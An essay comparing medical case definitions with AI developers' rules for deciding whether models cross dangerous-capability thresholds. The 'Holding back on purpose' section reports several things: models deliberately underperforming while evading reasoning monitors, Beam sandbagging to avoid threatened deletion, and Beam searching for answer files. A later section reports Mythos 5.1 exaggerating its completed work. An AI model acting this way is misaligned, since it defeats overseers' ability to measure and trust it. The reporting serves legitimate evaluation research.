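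Those models are old now, but the same pattern appears in newer ones on ordinary benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu puts the share at 79% for 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest share, 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports an exception to the pattern, a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though that result may rest on as few as five models.

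Much of this common factor reflects progress over time. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the factor. Size played a similar role among older models whose sizes were published. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found one factor that rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. So when a developer reports that its new model beat last year's on a hazard test, the improvement mostly reflects the general progress expected of a newer model.

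If dangerous ability grows with general ability, a hazard test should correlate with general benchmarks. Ren and colleagues interpret their own result this way, saying that more capable models have more potential for misuse. The correlation is therefore not necessarily a defect, and doctors don't discard a sign just because it occurs with other signs of the same disease. But a threshold requires a decision about one model, usually among others of about the same general ability. One of them might have had dangerous material removed from its training data, and another might have had extra training in biology. A test that mainly tracks general ability will give these two similar scores, even though the developer needs the test to tell them apart.

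The benchmarks contain some information beyond the common factor. Zhu predicted models' results on four tests of paid professional or tool-using work from their results on the other benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, a small gain, and with a different family of prediction methods the single average did better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model, and they found exceptions that depend on the developer. Claude models did better on a software-engineering benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images.

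Such exceptions suggest a more specific way to read a hazard score, by how far it exceeds what the model's general ability would predict. Beam came first among the 13 open-weight models on the pathogen test but only eighth on general molecular biology. A gap like that is more interesting than the 61% itself, but here it is weak evidence. The top five models on the pathogen test scored within one percentage point of each other, and Beam came eleventh on both tests that required biological design work with software tools.

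### Whether the test measures the danger at all

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. No physical test can confirm a personality trait, so they needed other ways to judge whether a questionnaire measures what it claims to, a property they call construct validity. Among other things, a test should agree with other tests of the same thing and should not agree too closely with tests of different things. Hazard tests do well on the first requirement but, judging by Ren and colleagues' correlations, badly on the second.

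Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often the makers of benchmarks check any of this. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

- 53% of the papers offered some evidence for construct validity.
- 32% compared the models with a human baseline.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
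- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Most papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". In addition, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to get. For instance, an exam written for people without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's result on it may not hold for harder numbers. The review's experts agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper, and the review covered benchmarks in general, without focusing on dangerous capabilities.

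The VCT is better than the typical benchmark in that review because virology experts wrote and checked its questions and it has a human baseline. But it lacks a link between the score and the harm. According to Reflection AI, the test measures practical knowledge and does not show whether a model would agree to help, whether its help would improve a user's performance, or whether the laboratory work would succeed. CB-1 is about all of those steps together.

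### Low scores that miss the ability

Even if high scores are weak evidence of danger, low scores can help rule it out, as PSA density does for doctors. But this works only if models that have the ability rarely fail the test. In the invented example, a fail lowered the probability of danger from 20% to about 5%. If one test run in ten goes wrong and produces a fail whatever the model can do, about 11% of dangerous models and 14.5% of the others will fail. The likelihood ratio of a fail then rises from 0.2 to 0.75, and a fail lowers the probability only to 16%. This modest error rate removes most of the test's value for clearing a model but doesn't change the value of a pass.

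Some of these errors are mundane. Reflection AI asked models to mark their answers in a format that used a dollar sign as a placeholder. Several models copied the dollar sign, so the software treated their correct answers as missing until the company corrected for it. Anthropic found that faulty tool calls had slightly lowered Opus 4.8's results and published revised ones.

A model's writing style can also lower its score. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 counts as notable, Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 and the generally stronger Mythos 5 scored only 0.77. Anthropic attributed the difference to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which often left out small steps that earned points under the scoring guide, and did not believe that the newer model knew less. Applied mechanically, the cut-off would have flagged Opus 4.7 but not Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 later scored 0.81 on the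 same task.

#### Effort

A low score may also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. On a test in which models design biological sequences, Anthropic normally allowed two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When it allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied eight earlier attempts with their scores, Mythos 5 improved on nearly every measure. The standard result was therefore not the model's limit, though we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time and tokens and how much from the earlier attempts.

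Repeated attempts can raise a score substantially. On one of the design tests in Reflection AI's report, Beam averaged 28% across its attempts, but 52% when only the best of three attempts at each task counted. The higher figure is more relevant to users who can recognise a good answer, because they can keep asking until one appears. A novice who can't will get results closer to the average. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes considerable expertise in both science and AI, so a test run by people without that expertise will understate what a skilled user could do.

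#### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can lower a model's score even when it could have answered correctly. Reflection AI counts any refusal on the VCT as a wrong answer. On another biology test, where it recorded refusals separately, leaving them out raised Beam's score from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth. The effect is small, but it matters more for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can try to train the refusals away.

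Anthropic deals with this by running many of its biological tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. Even this version refused or seemed to hold back on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions. Anthropic also ran these tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5 than the one it released. It expected the two to have similar abilities but did not compare them directly.

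#### Holding back on purpose

The hardest errors to catch are those the model itself produces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that in adversarial tests the model could deliberately underperform without being caught by the company's monitors, which read its written reasoning. It was also less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can hide an ability but not that it does so unprompted.

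Reflection AI instead gave its models a motive to underperform, telling them that showing advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. It then asked them questions they could normally answer. Beam gave wrong answers often enough for the company to study the behaviour, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught this with high accuracy. A similar model, GLM-5.3-Flash, underperformed too rarely to measure. Whether monitoring can show that a suspiciously low score was deliberate therefore seems to depend a lot on the model.

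Models can also recognise that they are taking a test. Anthropic found significant rates of this in Mythos 5, and what the model wrote did not always show it. Recognition alone could raise or lower a score. During the design tests, Beam searched its computing environment for files that might contain the expected answers. It found nothing useful, but finding the answers would have made its score falsely high.

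### What makes a result more specific

A more specific test is one that a strong but harmless model would probably fail. Unpublished material helps because a model cannot have memorised it. For two of its newer evaluations, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that kept both the data and the objectives private. A high score on such a test could still reflect general ability.

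The choice of human comparison also matters, because a cut-off at the top of a strong group can still distinguish between models, while the average expert score on the VCT no longer does. On the sequence-design test, Dyno had results from 57 people at the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one mark at the group's 75th percentile and another at its best score. Mythos 5 passed the lower mark, and on the design part only one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. The comparison is with a short effort, however, because participants were told to spend no more than two or three hours.

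The right comparison group also depends on the threshold. CB-2 is about replacing rare specialists, so it makes sense to compare a model with leading specialists. CB-1 is about what people with basic training can do, so a model's advantage over the average virologist is only indirectly relevant. An uplift trial would give more direct evidence.

Evaluators can also focus tests on the steps where general ability is not enough. In Dyno's other evaluation, models made predictions about a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat the reference tool on the basic version, so passing it had become as uninformative as passing the VCT. In some versions, the testers also supplied training data that could mislead a model that relied on it too heavily. With this data, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse than the reference tool and worse than they had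 when relying on their own reasoning alone. Mythos Preview did too, to a lesser extent, while Mythos 5 held steady. The test thus showed a difference in scientific judgement between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, whose VCT scores were a hundredth of a point apart. Anthropic still calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator, which in clinical terms makes it better for ruling the capability out than for confirming it.

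Tests on real targets, like those in OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, give the most specific results. If a model finds an unknown flaw in real software and its attack works on an isolated copy, testers can confirm the success directly, and a model without the skill would be very unlikely to succeed. A failure is much less informative, because the model might have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools.

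Biology has no equally safe way to check. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced during its evaluations would work. It now plans to drop a long-standing test of whether models can get DNA designs past suppliers' safety screening, because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. The automatic scoring can reject a design that might work and accept one that would not.

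## Rules for turning several criteria into one verdict

Without a safe way to confirm a biological capability, a developer has to judge from several imperfect results. The Centor score combines its signs in the simplest way, by giving each one point. Other medical definitions place more limits on weak signs. Fever, for example, appears in three of the five definitions below but cannot establish a case alone in any of them.

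### Major and minor signs

Rheumatic fever is an inflammatory illness that can follow strep throat and damage the heart. No single test can diagnose it, so CDC's *Diagnosing Acute Rheumatic Fever* tells doctors to use the Jones criteria, which date from 1944. The criteria divide signs into major and minor. The major signs are inflammation of the heart, arthritis, involuntary jerky movements, a distinctive rash, and lumps under the skin. The minor signs include fever, joint pain without arthritis, and raised markers of inflammation in the blood. Diagnosing a first attack requires two major signs, or one major and two minor. In most cases, the diagnosis also requires evidence of a recent strep infection, such as a positive throat culture.

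Minor signs can therefore support a diagnosis of first-time rheumatic fever, but no number of them is enough without a major sign. The criteria also forbid counting one problem twice. If a child has arthritis, which is a major sign, the child's joint pain does not count as a minor one. This kind of overlap made the product of the Centor likelihood ratios too high, and the rule here lets a doctor avoid it without any statistics.

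The current version, from 2015, has different rules for different populations. Earlier revisions had raised specificity but lowered sensitivity as the disease became rarer in the United States, and according to *In Search of the Holy Grail*, this sometimes led doctors to miss cases in places where it was still common. The 2015 criteria keep the strict rules for low-risk populations, such as those with fewer than 2 cases per 100,000 school-age children. Elsewhere, arthritis in a single joint counts as a major sign, and so does pain in several joints once the doctor has excluded other causes. The cut-off for one of the blood markers is also half as high.

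A child who recently had strep throat now has a fever, pain in several joints and strongly raised blood markers. In a low-risk population, these count as three minor signs and the child does not meet the criteria for rheumatic fever. In a higher-risk population, the joint pain counts as a major sign and the child meets them. The difference makes sense because the prior probability of rheumatic fever is higher in the second population. NHS England lowered its threshold for antibiotics during a strep outbreak for the same kind of reason. CDC applies the same logic to patients who have had rheumatic fever before. For them, three minor signs and a documented strep infection are enough for a presumptive diagnosis if the doctor has excluded more likely causes.

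### Verdicts with a middle grade

Endocarditis is an infection of the inner lining of the heart, usually of a valve. The Duke criteria also use major and minor signs, but they allow three verdicts. Fowler, Durack and colleagues, in *The 2023 Duke-International Society for Cardiovascular Infectious Diseases Criteria for Infective Endocarditis*, updated the signs and kept this structure:

| Verdict | Clinical findings |
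|---|---|
| Definite | 2 major, or 1 major and 3 minor, or 5 minor |
| Possible | 1 major and 1 minor, or 3 minor |
| Rejected | Anything less, or a firm alternative diagnosis |

The major signs come from blood tests, heart imaging and, since 2023, what a surgeon sees during an operation. A fever above 38°C and an artificial valve are minor signs. Examination of infected heart tissue can also establish a definite case. A suspected case is rejected if the infection goes away after less than four days of antibiotics.

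The number of positive blood cultures that counts as a major sign of endocarditis depends on the bacterium. One that commonly causes endocarditis has to grow in two separate sets of cultures, while one that rarely does has to grow in three. Repeating the culture protects against contamination, because a stray bacterium from the skin is unlikely to get into all three samples. It doesn't help when the bacterium really is in the patient's blood but came from somewhere else, such as an infected wound, because the wound could then make all three cultures positive. The Duke criteria cover this case with a separate rule, under which doctors have a firm alternative diagnosis if they find another source for an untypical bacterium, the infection clears quickly and the heart looks normal on imaging.

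The 2023 changes increased both the number of cases caught and the number of false alarms, which is mostly what one would expect from a lower cut-off. *Evaluation of the 2023 Duke-International Society of Cardiovascular Infectious Diseases Criteria* covered 2,132 suspected episodes at two university hospitals. Sensitivity rose from 70% under the earlier clinical criteria to 84%, and specificity fell from 74% to 60%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1, while a negative result became more reassuring.

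A middle grade can also contain many unresolved cases. In *Performance of the 2023 Duke-International Society of Cardiovascular Infectious Diseases Diagnostic Criteria*, researchers reclassified 4,050 episodes of bacteria in the blood. Of these, 475 moved from rejected to possible, but only 13 moved from possible to definite. In another validation study, summarised in JournalFeed's *Should We Use New Duke Criteria for Infective Endocarditis?*, counting "possible" as positive gave a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 21%. A patient graded at least "possible" is thus only slightly more likely to have endocarditis than before the assessment, and the grade is mainly useful as a reason to do more tests.

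The Brighton Collaboration, which writes standard definitions of illnesses reported after vaccination, has a finer scale. *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings* explains that its levels run from 1, the most certain, to 5, not a case. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the definition requires signs from at least two organ systems. *The Prevalence of Immediate Hypersensitivity Reactions to the BNT162b2 mRNA Vaccine* gives the combinations. Level 1 requires a major skin sign, such as hives over much of the body, and a major breathing or circulation sign. If the breathing or circulation sign is only minor, the case drops to level 2. Red, itchy eyes and a persistent dry cough are minor signs. More skin signs cannot replace a sign from a second system, which is sensible because a single skin reaction could cause all of them.

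These grades let each user of the data choose how strict to be. *Anaphylactic and nonanaphylactic reactions to SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports 19 cases of anaphylaxis after about 7.6 million doses of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Ten cases were at level 1, eight at level 2 and one at level 3. The rate is 2.5 cases per million doses if all three levels count, or 1.3 if only level 1 does.

Level 4 is for reports with too little information to decide. *Neonatal seizures*, another Brighton definition, uses this category when evidence is missing, separating these reports from those that investigators have shown not to be cases. AI developers could use the same distinction. A low score after weak elicitation belongs at level 4, and treating it as level 5 would clear a model that nobody has properly tested.

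### Entry tests, weights and other explanations

Lupus is an autoimmune disease that can affect almost any organ, and two patients may have no symptoms in common. The 1997 criteria kept the 1982 rule, which required any four of eleven items. One item was a positive test for antinuclear antibodies (ANA), which attack the contents of the body's own cells. In *European League Against Rheumatism (EULAR)/American College of Rheumatology (ACR) SLE classification criteria*, Aringer, Brinks and colleagues measured how well this test and the newer items perform in 1,197 people with lupus and 1,074 with conditions that resemble it. The likelihood ratios in this table are calculated from their figures.

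| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio if present | Role since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ANA | 99.5% | 19.4% | 1.2 | Entry test, no points |
| Fever | 14.8% | 95.3% | 3.1 | 2 points |
| Low complement (C3 or C4 protein) | 71.7% | 83.0% | 4.2 | 3 points |
| Joint involvement | 72.0% | 90.9% | 7.9 | 6 points |
| Antibodies to double-stranded DNA | 75.6% | 93.7% | 12 | 6 points |

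A positive ANA test used to count for a quarter of the evidence needed to classify a patient as having lupus, although it barely helps distinguish lupus from similar diseases. A negative test is strong evidence against lupus, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.03. The 2019 criteria use the test only to exclude patients. A positive result is required but earns no points, and patients then need 10 points from the other items, at least one of which must be clinical.

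The weights run from 2 points to 10, and one severe form of kidney inflammation scores enough points on its own to reach the threshold. The weights came mostly from expert judgement. *2019 EULAR/ACR Classification Criteria for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Aringer, Costenbader and Daikh, 2019) describes how 17 specialists made 74 choices between pairs of criteria, which software used to calculate the weights. The team later adjusted some of them using patient data. In the table, items with higher likelihood ratios generally have more points.

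#### Explaining a sign away

Fever and joint involvement are more specific in this table than one would expect of such common complaints, because an item counts only if nothing else is a more likely explanation. Arthritis in a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, for example, earns no points. Without this rule, sensitivity would barely rise, while the specificity of joint involvement would fall from 90.9% to 57.6% and its likelihood ratio from 7.9 to about 1.7.

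*New Criteria for Lupus* (Aringer, Leuchten and Johnson, 2020) points out that the older criteria tried to list the exclusions for each item, and the lists grew long without ever being complete. A single general rule is shorter but requires more judgment from the doctor, who must decide what probably caused a symptom before knowing what disease the patient has. The hospitals that supplied the data already had a diagnosis for each patient, which may have made the rule look more effective than it would be in patients not yet diagnosed.

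#### Counting related signs once

The 2019 criteria also group their items into ten domains, such as skin, blood and kidneys, and count only the highest-scoring item in each. Hair loss and mouth ulcers are worth 2 points each and a discoid rash is worth 4, but a patient with all three gets 4 points, not 8. The designers adopted this rule because some items within the same domain were modestly correlated (0.22 to 0.33) among people with early lupus.

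Together these changes raised sensitivity without lowering specificity. In a validation group of 696 people with lupus and 574 without it, the new rule had a sensitivity of 96.1%, compared with 82.8% for the 1997 criteria, so it correctly identified about 93 more patients. Specificity was 93.4% for both. A rival set from 2012 matched the new rule's sensitivity, but its specificity was only 83.7%. However, a later meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of the European League against rheumatism/American College of Rheumatology-2019*, found that the new rule had good sensitivity but only moderate specificity.

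### Five symptoms out of nine

Psychiatrists diagnose a major depressive episode with a simpler rule. The patient must have at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest. The other seven include fatigue, poor concentration and changes in sleep or appetite, which are all common in people who are not depressed. These seven count equally, and because each is weak evidence on its own, the rule requires several symptoms, including a core one.

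A patient can meet this rule with any of 227 combinations of symptoms. A patient with both core symptoms needs at least three of the other seven, which allows 99 combinations, and a patient with only one core symptom needs at least four, which allows 64 for each core symptom. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* cites a study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients in which 170 of the 227 combinations appeared.

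Two patients with the same diagnosis can therefore have very different symptoms. One might have depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, restlessness and fatigue. Another might have loss of interest, excessive sleep, guilt, poor concentration and suicidal thoughts. Because each patient meets five of the nine items on the list, they must share at least one. These two share only disturbed sleep, in opposite forms.

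If a rule triggers safeguards, it is a practical problem when models can meet it with very different signs. If a developer required any five of nine signs of dangerous capability, two models could cross the threshold with only one sign in common and need different safeguards. The developer would have to publish which signs were present along with the verdict. This problem is separate from the question of validity, which is whether psychiatric criteria identify a real condition.

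### What counting can achieve

How much a count improves on its separate signs is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that there are five signs, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. Each one alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, which is small. If the signs are independent among cases and also among non-cases, the chance that at least *k* of *n* are present is

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

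Here *p* is the chance that any one sign is present, which is 0.8 in a case and 0.3 in a non-case. C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signs from *n*. The chance that a case has at least four of the five signs is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 0.74.

| Signs required, out of five | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 17% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 99% | 53% | 2.1 |
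| 3 | 94% | 84% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 74% | 97% | 24 |
| 5 | 33% | 99.8% | 135 |

Requiring three of the five signs gives better sensitivity and specificity than relying on one sign. Moving the cut-off on a single test can't improve both at once, as the prostate data showed. Requiring four signs lowers sensitivity somewhat, but meeting that rule is strong evidence even though each sign is weak on its own.

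All of this assumes that the five signs are independent. If they always agree, three or more are present exactly when any one of them is, so the rule has the same 80% and 70% as a single sign.

Real signs are usually somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to assume that all five signs agree completely in 30% of people, cases and non-cases alike, and are independent in the other 70%. Each sign is still right as often as before, but any two now have a correlation of 0.3 among cases and among non-cases. The lupus correlations are about this size, although the two kinds of figure are not exactly comparable. The last column below shows the probability that a person with at least four signs has the condition, given a prior of 10%.

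| Share of people in whom all five signs agree | At least 3 of 5: sensitivity / specificity | At least 4 of 5: sensitivity / specificity | Probability after at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% / 84% | 74% / 97% | 73% |
| 30% | 90% / 80% | 76% / 89% | 43% |
| 60% | 86% / 75% | 77% / 81% | 31% |
| Everyone | 80% / 70% | 80% / 70% | 23% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 more than triples the false alarms under the four-sign rule, from 3% of non-cases to 11%. At that rate, a person who meets the rule probably doesn't have the condition. With three signs the effect is smaller, and the rule still does better than a single sign on both measures.

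Adding more signs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In the 30% row, the signs all agree in 30% of non-cases, and in 30% of those they are all wrong, so 9% of non-cases have every sign. A rule that counts signs will wrongly classify these people as cases, however many signs it uses. The likelihood ratio of a positive result therefore cannot exceed about 10, whereas with independent signs it has no limit.

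### When several criteria beat one score

A second criterion adds to the first if, among people who meet the first, it is more common in cases than in non-cases. The larger this difference, the more it adds. If nearly everyone who meets the first criterion also meets the second, whether or not they have the condition, the second adds almost nothing, even if it performs well alone. So several criteria work better than one score when each separates cases from non-cases at least a little and their errors have different causes.

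Tests of the same underlying ability may well fail this condition. A model with strong general ability but no dangerous capability would probably pass tests of virology, molecular biology and laboratory methods, all because of that general ability. Similarly, a patient with a group C infection can have all four Centor signs because they can all result from the same inflamed throat. Passing all three tests would therefore be little more evidence of dangerous capability than passing one.

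Nobody can calculate how bad this is for AI. Benchmark scores are correlated across models, but the harmful part is the correlation among models that lack the dangerous capability, and measuring it would require knowing which models those are. The lupus team could check its items for overlap because it already knew which patients had lupus.

Passing several tests that nearly every strong model passes adds little evidence of danger, even if the tests are independent. In the earlier invented example, one pass raised the probability of danger from 20% to 20.7%. Passing five independent tests of that quality would raise it only to 23.5%. Such a test is more suitable as an entry criterion, as ANA is for lupus, but only if models that have the capability almost never fail it.

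A single cause, such as refusals, deliberate underperformance or weak elicitation, can also lower a model's scores on every test in a set, and five failed tests would then be no more reassuring than one.

Developers could borrow the lupus rule and treat all written knowledge tests as a single domain in which only the best result counts. The other domains would need evidence with different sources of error. An uplift trial could provide this, since a model can know a great deal and still be of little use to a novice, as most of the participants found in Reflection AI's planning exercise. But if the model refuses to help, both the trial and the written tests would understate its capability, so the developer would have to remove the refusals before running the trial.

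## How developers now decide that a model has crossed a threshold

No AI developer has published a rule like the one for lupus, which gives each finding a weight and decides by the total. When Anthropic and OpenAI decided in September 2026 whether their strongest models had crossed a threshold, both companies collected many signs and their staff judged the evidence as a whole.

| Question | Signs | Cut-offs | Combination rule | Verdict |
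|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 replace rare weapons experts (CB-2)? | Automated tests, expert ratings, a team exercise | For the automated tests only | None published | Not crossed, but extra safeguards |
| Can Mythos 5.1 automate AI research or dramatically speed it up? | Staff experience, an internal test, trends in capability and research speed | 85% on the internal test; a doubling of speed | Either of two conditions | Not crossed |
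| Does OpenAI's Astra have Critical cyber ability? | Benchmarks, expert-led attacks on real software | None published | Either of two conditions | Crossed |

Each either-or rule in the table joins two descriptions of a dangerous ability. The two companies mostly have not said which test results would be enough to show that a model meets either one.

### Biology: five marks out of seven

In September, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

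Anthropic reached no firm conclusion on CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. It finds it hard to be fully confident that any model has crossed this threshold, but it was already treating weaker models as if they had. Its CB-1 safeguards were therefore already in place, and a more certain conclusion would have changed little. Similarly, doctors who followed the 2001 American guidance on sore throats gave antibiotics to adults with all four Centor signs without waiting for a test.

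CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, needed a real decision. Anthropic had set marks in advance for a "notable" result on each automated test:

| Test | Threshold it bears on | Mark for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81, reached |
| Long virology task 2 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.87, reached |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.58, reached |
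| DNA screening test | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10, not reached |
| Dyno sequence design, lower mark | CB-2 | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants | Reached |
| Dyno sequence design, higher mark | CB-2 | Average above the best human participant | Not reached |
| Dyno virus prediction | CB-2 | Beats a reference tool using the model's own knowledge | Reached |

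Mythos 5.1 reached five of the seven marks, including two of the three that bear on CB-2. Under a rule of "most marks reached", the model would have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic treats the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it relied mainly on people for the verdict. The tests are short, and the company picks them to bring out particular abilities, so they may miss what happens when someone uses a model over months of real research.

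A panel of specialists in biology, chemistry and biosecurity worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as good as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

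A team exercise produced evidence on the other side. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought they could not have done the task without the model.

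CB-2 is about whether a model can stand in for scarce expertise, and in this exercise the model largely did. Anthropic agrees that the generalists mostly overcame their lack of specialist knowledge. The result falls short of CB-2 because a plant pathologist is not one of the few world-leading specialists the threshold describes, and because a written plan leaves out the laboratory work. The exercise is still probably the most direct evidence about substitution in the assessment, but readers cannot tell how much weight it received.

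Anthropic decided the matter on a list of weaknesses that it considers disqualifying. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, and it tended to produce the same design however they prompted it. Its strategic judgement was poor: it built on whatever plan a user proposed and gave optimistic reassurances until challenged. It sometimes misreported what published papers had concluded, and it gave laboratory estimates that turned out to be guesses. Catching each of these mistakes takes an expert, so a team without one could not rely on the model.

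These weaknesses work like the exclusion criteria in a case definition. A doctor does not diagnose endocarditis if the infection clears within four days, whatever the other signs, and Anthropic does not declare CB-2 crossed while the model has these weaknesses. But doctors have the four-day limit in writing before they see the patient. Anthropic already treated weak ideas and poor judgement as disqualifying when it assessed Mythos 5 in June, but it added the other two after testing Mythos 5.1. It has not said how much a model would have to improve on any of the four before that weakness stopped being disqualifying.

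Most of the experts used an earlier "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse requests, and this may also have biased the result. Anthropic suspects that this model's weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the model it released. It saw similar faults in the released model and kept its verdict, with modestly less confidence.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, but gave it wider biology safeguards than weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. In practice, Anthropic therefore has a middle grade, like "possible" endocarditis, but no published criteria for placing a model in it. The judgment also depends on how the threshold is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and that Anthropic acknowledges its models may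 do that.

#### The November update

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division as before, with strong safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application. The company again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes results from two larger team exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found subtle failures of judgement throughout.

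One sign had nearly doubled while another stayed low, and Anthropic had no published rule for which should count for more. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but wants to know what higher number would have reversed it. He worries that each model will look like a modest improvement on the last until somebody finds a way around the remaining weaknesses, and that this method would not reveal the change in advance.

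### AI research: a cut-off at twice the speed

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that automate AI research, since rapid progress could outrun efforts to keep the technology safe. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the pace.

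#### Could the model replace the staff?

Anthropic did not run many of its automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because earlier models had already beaten the best human results on them. It relied mainly on the experience of its own staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior staff. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished, and ignored important instructions.

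Anthropic also has a harder test, CoBench, built from its own past problems. Testers give the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and messages from a moment when something had gone wrong, and ask it to find the cause. Another model compares the answer with the cause that engineers eventually found. Anthropic expects any model able to replace its research staff to score at least 85%, and perhaps much more, but Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%.

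The 85% mark works like the ANA test for lupus. A score below it is evidence that the model cannot replace Anthropic's researchers, but a higher score would not establish that it can. Doctors know how rarely lupus patients test negative because researchers have tested more than a thousand of them. The 85% mark, however, is an informed guess, because nobody has yet tested a model that can do the job.

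Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic says the newer model's shorter investigations may have lowered its score, but doubts that the effect was large.

METR supplied an outside opinion, based on ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Mythos 5.1 was particularly good at training a small language model on a limited budget, a task with a clear measure of success, though METR thought that Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument, which need more judgement. METR concluded that it probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR also said that it was not checking whether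 Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly.

In November, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

#### Has research doubled in speed?

The acceleration condition is much more disputed. In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Part of its evidence was its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, against 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. All three were above the trend of earlier years. Anthropic interpreted this as a single jump in April, with Claude Mythos Preview, after which progress continued at its old pace from a higher level.

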